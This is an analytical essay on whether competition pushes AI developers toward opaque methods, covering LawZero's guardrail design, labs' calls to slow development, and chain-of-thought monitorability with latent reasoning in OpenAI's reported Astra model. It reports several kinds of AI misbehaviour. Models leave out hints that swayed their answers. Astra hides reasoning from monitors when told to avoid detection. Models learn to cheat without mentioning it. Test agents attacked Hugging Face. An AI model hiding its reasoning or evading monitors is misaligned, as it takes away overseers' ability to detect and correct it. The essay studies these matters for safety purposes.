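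*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate process would relabel the data before training, so that most of what people have written becomes a record of somebody's claim. The sentence "this drug is safe" would become "the manufacturer said in 2019 that this drug is safe". The network would then estimate how likely it is that the drug is safe, given everything in the data. It would learn that people flatter, lie and try to stay alive, but as facts to explain rather than behaviour to copy.

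Training would never reward the network for what happens after someone uses its predictions, so it would have no incentive to influence people. A chatbot rewarded for approval, by contrast, can learn to flatter its users. A second component would suggest statements that bear on a question, and the network would estimate the probability that each is true. Users could then read some of the considerations behind a prediction, but they still couldn't see how the network arrived at each probability.

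A guardrail would check every answer before the system releases it. The network would estimate the probability p of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and if it doesn't. The system would withhold the answer if giving it raised the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of harm is 2% with the answer and 1% without it. The log-odds are −3.89 and −4.60, a difference of about 0.70, so the system would withhold the answer if the limit was 0.5.

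The paper's main result is a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous network. The idea is that a network could get past the guardrail and cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose this took 20 particular errors, each with a one in ten chance of occurring by accident. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰.

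The same weights produce all of a network's answers, so its errors are unlikely to be independent, and one flaw could distort many answers at once. The guarantee from Bengio and colleagues doesn't depend on full independence, but it does depend on dangerous networks being rare and on training not favouring them by accident. Someone who could read the network might be able to check this directly. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the relabelling process must achieve but don't provide a finished program for it. LawZero's 2026 result is therefore an argument for a design, and nobody yet knows how capable the system would be.

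LawZero has no customers but depends on industry in other ways. At its launch, Bengio planned to train its Scientist AI with openly available AI models. In July 2026, LawZero announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources (LawZero, 2026). Bengio also wants the Scientist AI to monitor companies' AI agents and, according to TRT World, says it must be at least as smart as they are. Because it has to keep pace with those agents, LawZero can't simply choose a slower method and wait.

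### Dates, founders and money

Except in MIRI's case, the year a project started predicts its method better than its funding source does. The Japanese ministry and Lenat chose logic in the early 1980s, when neural networks could do very little. OpenAI, the developers of OLMo and Apertus, and LawZero all started after AlexNet and chose neural networks.

Developers with nothing to sell seem to have followed the most successful method of their time, much as companies did. Better performance by neural networks would explain this, but so would lock-in. Developers who started after 2012 could get suitable chips, free software and trained researchers for neural networks on a far larger scale than for any other method. Founders also tend to choose methods they know. Lenat had become known for his work in symbolic AI, while Sutskever and Bengio had helped to create deep learning.

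Small budgets can't explain every failure. The Fifth Generation project spent about three times as much as OpenAI received in donations, even before adjusting for inflation, but it spent the money on logic and specialized computers. No project of that size seems to have looked for a readable method that learns from data as broadly as gradient descent does. A developer without rivals would probably want to look for one first.

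Developers who don't need customers still have to satisfy their funders, and quick, impressive results help with that too. TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that LawZero aimed to demonstrate its method so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train a system as large as the leading ones. MIRI's donors were unusually patient. They gave so much in 2020 that MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser, even though its main research had produced little. MIRI still changed course because of progress elsewhere, and ARIA cancelled part of its own programme for the same reason.

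### What competing laboratories say they would do

The leading AI companies have also described what they would do under less competitive pressure. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help create ways of slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that both companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause.

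Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that they may soon need to slow down, but that no laboratory can risk doing so alone. This closely resembles the example of two developers and one prize, where each builds the riskier design because the other might. But the developers in that example choose between an opaque design and a legible one, while the companies are discussing how fast to improve the design they already have.

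In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says commercial incentives make the risks of AI worse. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. Under his proposal, Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

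Amodei would use the time gained from a slowdown for safer operations, alignment (making models pursue what people intend), interpretability and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Interpretability here means examining a network after training. In an earlier essay, Amodei calls understanding how models work overridingly important and says that people had long thought it impossible. He now argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. On this view, developers have to build a capable opaque system first to have something to study. A developer who wanted AI to be interpretable by design would try to settle on a method for that before building a powerful system.

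A year or two would also be too short to change methods, at least if sparse language models are a guide to the computation needed. Some critics want a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very low would take many years. He doubts that the United States could wait that long without an international agreement, since its lead over China is much shorter. That might be enough time to develop a readable alternative, although Lifland's concern is aligning AI, not replacing neural networks.

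Lifland was responding to Amodei's (2026) second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of Amodei's reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so without commercial competition he would still have rivals he takes at least as seriously. He also says Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate.

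Companies also have reasons to say such things regardless of what they would do. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that everyone joined could help the leader stay ahead. Other companies are less keen. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, complained about rival laboratories' talk of "doom" on the day his chief scientist signed the statement. Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies might keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

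Neither the statement nor Amodei's three-step plan proposes replacing neural networks with something people can read. That may be because the companies think no good alternative exists. But they have invested many billions of dollars in neural networks and employ experts in them, so they would be unlikely to suggest an alternative even if one existed.

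## Readable reasoning under pressure for efficiency

Many language models now write out intermediate steps in ordinary words before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is one of the few parts of an opaque system's reasoning that people can read. Developers may be able to make models cheaper to run or more capable by replacing some of these words with internal numbers, so AI companies already face a choice between readability and efficiency.

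### Why models reason in words

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced for that token and earlier ones. A result from the last layer can reach the first only if the model outputs a token and then reads it as input.

Suppose a problem takes 300 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model with 100 layers can do one step per layer. To solve it, the model must write down an intermediate result at least twice, for example after steps 100 and 200. It could solve an 80-step problem without writing down any intermediate results.

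This explains why hard reasoning has to pass through tokens, but not why the tokens form readable sentences. The likely reason, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, is that models first learn from human writing, including passages where people work through a problem. The essay also points out that companies adopted chains of thought to make models more capable, and that the safety benefit was a coincidence. In this case, competition favored a method that also let people read more of a model's reasoning.

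In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face, and investigators read the agents' chains of thought to piece together what had happened. They had few other ways to do so, according to Peter Wildeford of the think tank AI Policy Network (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*).

However, nobody can read the calculations that produce each word, and the written reasoning can omit something that affected the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

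The model could use the hint in those questions without writing about it. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation when a task is hard enough. So a reader is more likely to notice a long, complicated plan than a small bias.

### What an internal vector can hold

In latent reasoning, a model carries intermediate steps in its internal numbers instead of in words. This could be efficient because those numbers can hold far more information than a token. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. Inside the network, the same step might be a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. The model would have to write almost 4,000 tokens to match that.

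These are upper limits, and the usable amount is much smaller because many slightly different vectors have the same effect on the rest of the network. But a vector can also keep several possibilities open, such as by giving some weight to three roads at once, while someone planning a route in words has to name them one at a time. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which models seem to search in this way before settling on an answer.

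Developers can build latent reasoning in two ways. One is to feed the vector from the last layer straight back into the first, so that the model writes nothing for that step. The other is to run some layers several times before each token. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which passes each token through the same 22 layers twice, giving it 44 layers of processing without extra weights. A looped model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens.

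### How much latent reasoning saves

In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues tested Coconut, a method that has a model reason in vectors instead of words. They taught GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason in words, then gradually replaced its written steps with vectors. On school mathematics problems, the model then used about 8 tokens and vectors per answer instead of 25 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 42.9% to 34.1%. On logic puzzles that required planning ahead, it used 14 instead of 49, and its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 97%.

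In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, which repeated one block of layers an average of 32 times during training. Its scores on reasoning tests improved with more repetitions, up to the point where it used as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters, so the method saved memory but not computation.

Researchers have since refined both approaches. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that existing methods typically reason with only around ten latent tokens. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) claims a better combination of accuracy and efficiency than written reasoning. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few latent steps shorten the text that follows them, but it tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Kimi K2 is almost 600 times larger,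 and results from small models may not hold for large ones.

Latent reasoning is also harder to teach, because people can't write out the correct vectors for a model to imitate, as they can with good reasoning in words. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) says researchers have no generally agreed method of training latent reasoning.

Estimates of the savings from loops vary widely. Kahn writes that unnamed studies have found savings of 50% to 90% in computation. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a much more modest finding, that running a block twice makes a model perform as if it had about 1.38 times as many parameters. Since the second pass roughly doubles that block's computation, most of the benefit is again in memory. A comment on the post puts the speed advantage of Loopie, a looped model from July 2026, at about 30%.

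The number of loops has also fallen as looped models have grown. According to an AI-written summary in the same post, Geiping's model used 32 loops, Ouro used four and Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, uses two. The post's author had not read most of the papers. If that trend is right, a developer that cares only about efficiency would currently choose few loops.

### Whether a leading model uses it

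In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used loops in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says the report relied on an anonymous source. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it and replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had the equivalent of 120 layers (an invented figure), Astra would have at most 240 before it had to produce a token. As of early October 2026, no company had announced a leading model that replaces written reasoning entirely with vectors.

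Raschka considers the alarm exaggerated because looping only reuses layers. A model that runs 32 layers twice has no more steps of hidden reasoning than one with 64 separate layers, and few people objected as developers added layers over the years.

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a forum post, tests whether Astra can do more without writing than OpenAI's figure suggests. Models had to keep track of a series of additions without writing anything down. Astra handled roughly four times as many additions as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as many as GPT-4. The author accepts that the result proves nothing by itself, and better training could also explain it.

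Many critics worried more about what would come next. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, pointed out that the number of loops was low for now but could easily be increased. Others feared that competitors would copy OpenAI and go further. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* ("OpenAI taught Astra to think differently"), citing The Information, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing similar methods.

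Competition gives developers a motive besides efficiency to hide part of a model's reasoning. Rivals can train a cheaper model on the text a stronger one produces, a practice called distillation. Kahn notes that hiding some of the reasoning makes this harder.

### The case for keeping the words

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety, and urged developers to study how to preserve it. Its roughly forty authors, many of them from competing companies, included Pachocki and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

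In a talk later that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) described latent reasoning as only one of several threats. Long training by trial and error may make a model's language drift from normal English. Developers may also spoil the reasoning as evidence by grading it, because a model that loses reward whenever its reasoning mentions cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Korbak wants developers to measure their models' monitorability, meaning how well an observer can predict misbehaviour and other properties of interest, and to consider the results when deciding what to train and release.

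One proposal is to use extra computation to preserve legibility. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". If, to use invented figures, the smaller model were a quarter of the size but wrote eight times as much, each token would take about a quarter of the computation, so each answer would take 8 × ¼ = 2 times as much. That is far less computation than a sparse transformer would need, but this approach would also preserve much less legibility.

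As in the example of two developers and one prize, a company with rivals may not accept even a small loss of efficiency to keep reasoning readable, unless they all agree to accept it and can check one another. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers one way to check, which is to measure how long a chain of calculations a model can perform without passing through words. An inspector could calculate this length from the model's design before training begins, whereas measurements of monitorability depend on which tests people use.

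The companies would still have to agree on a limit. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, has suggested that a model reasons mainly in text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without producing readable tokens. He puts GPT-3 at about 400 operations per token, so a similar model could loop 250 times between readable tokens and stay within that limit. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argues that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, has asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

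### Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI's own tests suggest that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring models, even without a switch to vectors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models, measured by having a second model read the chain of thought and answer questions about what Astra did. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra wrote more.

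In two tests it did not. One added a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion changed the answers Astra tended to give, but its reasoning read as if it had reached them independently, much as the older models' reasoning left out the hints.

Astra can also follow instructions about its own reasoning, for example to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In March 2026, OpenAI had described its models' poor control over their reasoning as a good thing in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

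OpenAI released the model anyway. It says Astra respects safety restrictions better than its predecessor, and that monitors can also watch its actions. The company promises not to let monitoring decline further than a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the system card does not give the limit.

Training practice does not obviously explain the change. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says OpenAI has tried not to supervise the reasoning process, so the automated graders that score a model's work during training should not see its chain of thought. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure from such supervision affected Astra. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI accidentally broke this rule in some of the training for recent models. Redwood mostly agreed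 with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability.

The role of loops is less clear. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI was confident the architecture had not caused the shift. But the system card makes that claim only about Astra's control over its reasoning, not about the whole decline in monitorability.

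Pachocki blames other changes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers do have to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better initial training lets them solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

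If Pachocki is right, much of the decline is a side effect of greater ability, and a developer without rivals that trained an equally capable model in the same way would probably see it too. But it would be freer to delay releasing the model. Pachocki says OpenAI focused on scaling because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, and he now thinks no laboratory can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

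### What the companies' choices would reveal

If companies gave up readable reasoning to keep pace with one another, that would support the view that competition selects opaque methods, but only if a developer without rivals would have kept readable reasoning. Such a developer also has to pay for chips and electricity, so it might give up readable reasoning too if the savings were large enough.

Coconut used about a third as many steps as written reasoning. If a leading model saved as much at equal accuracy, a developer that kept written reasoning would need about three times as much computation. With computation growing fivefold a year, it could make up the difference in about eight months (ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.68 years). If it relied only on the price of computation halving every two years, it would need just over three years. A developer that valued legibility could accept either delay, so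 companies that abandoned written reasoning for a saving of this size would probably do so because of their rivals. If latent reasoning could do something that no amount of written reasoning could, even a developer without rivals might switch.

Continued restraint would show that competition does not always determine how companies build models, but only if the companies were giving something up. OpenAI says it limits Astra's depth to preserve monitoring. Astral Codex Ten suggests another reason to use few loops, since computation spent on repeating layers is not available for writing more tokens. A company that chose not to release a cheaper or more capable latent model it already had would be better evidence of restraint.

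Developers could also end up with less readable reasoning without choosing to abandon it, because stronger models need to write out fewer steps. That would fit the view that capable AI will be opaque no matter who builds it. But a developer without rivals could choose a smaller model that has to write out its reasoning, and pay more for each answer.
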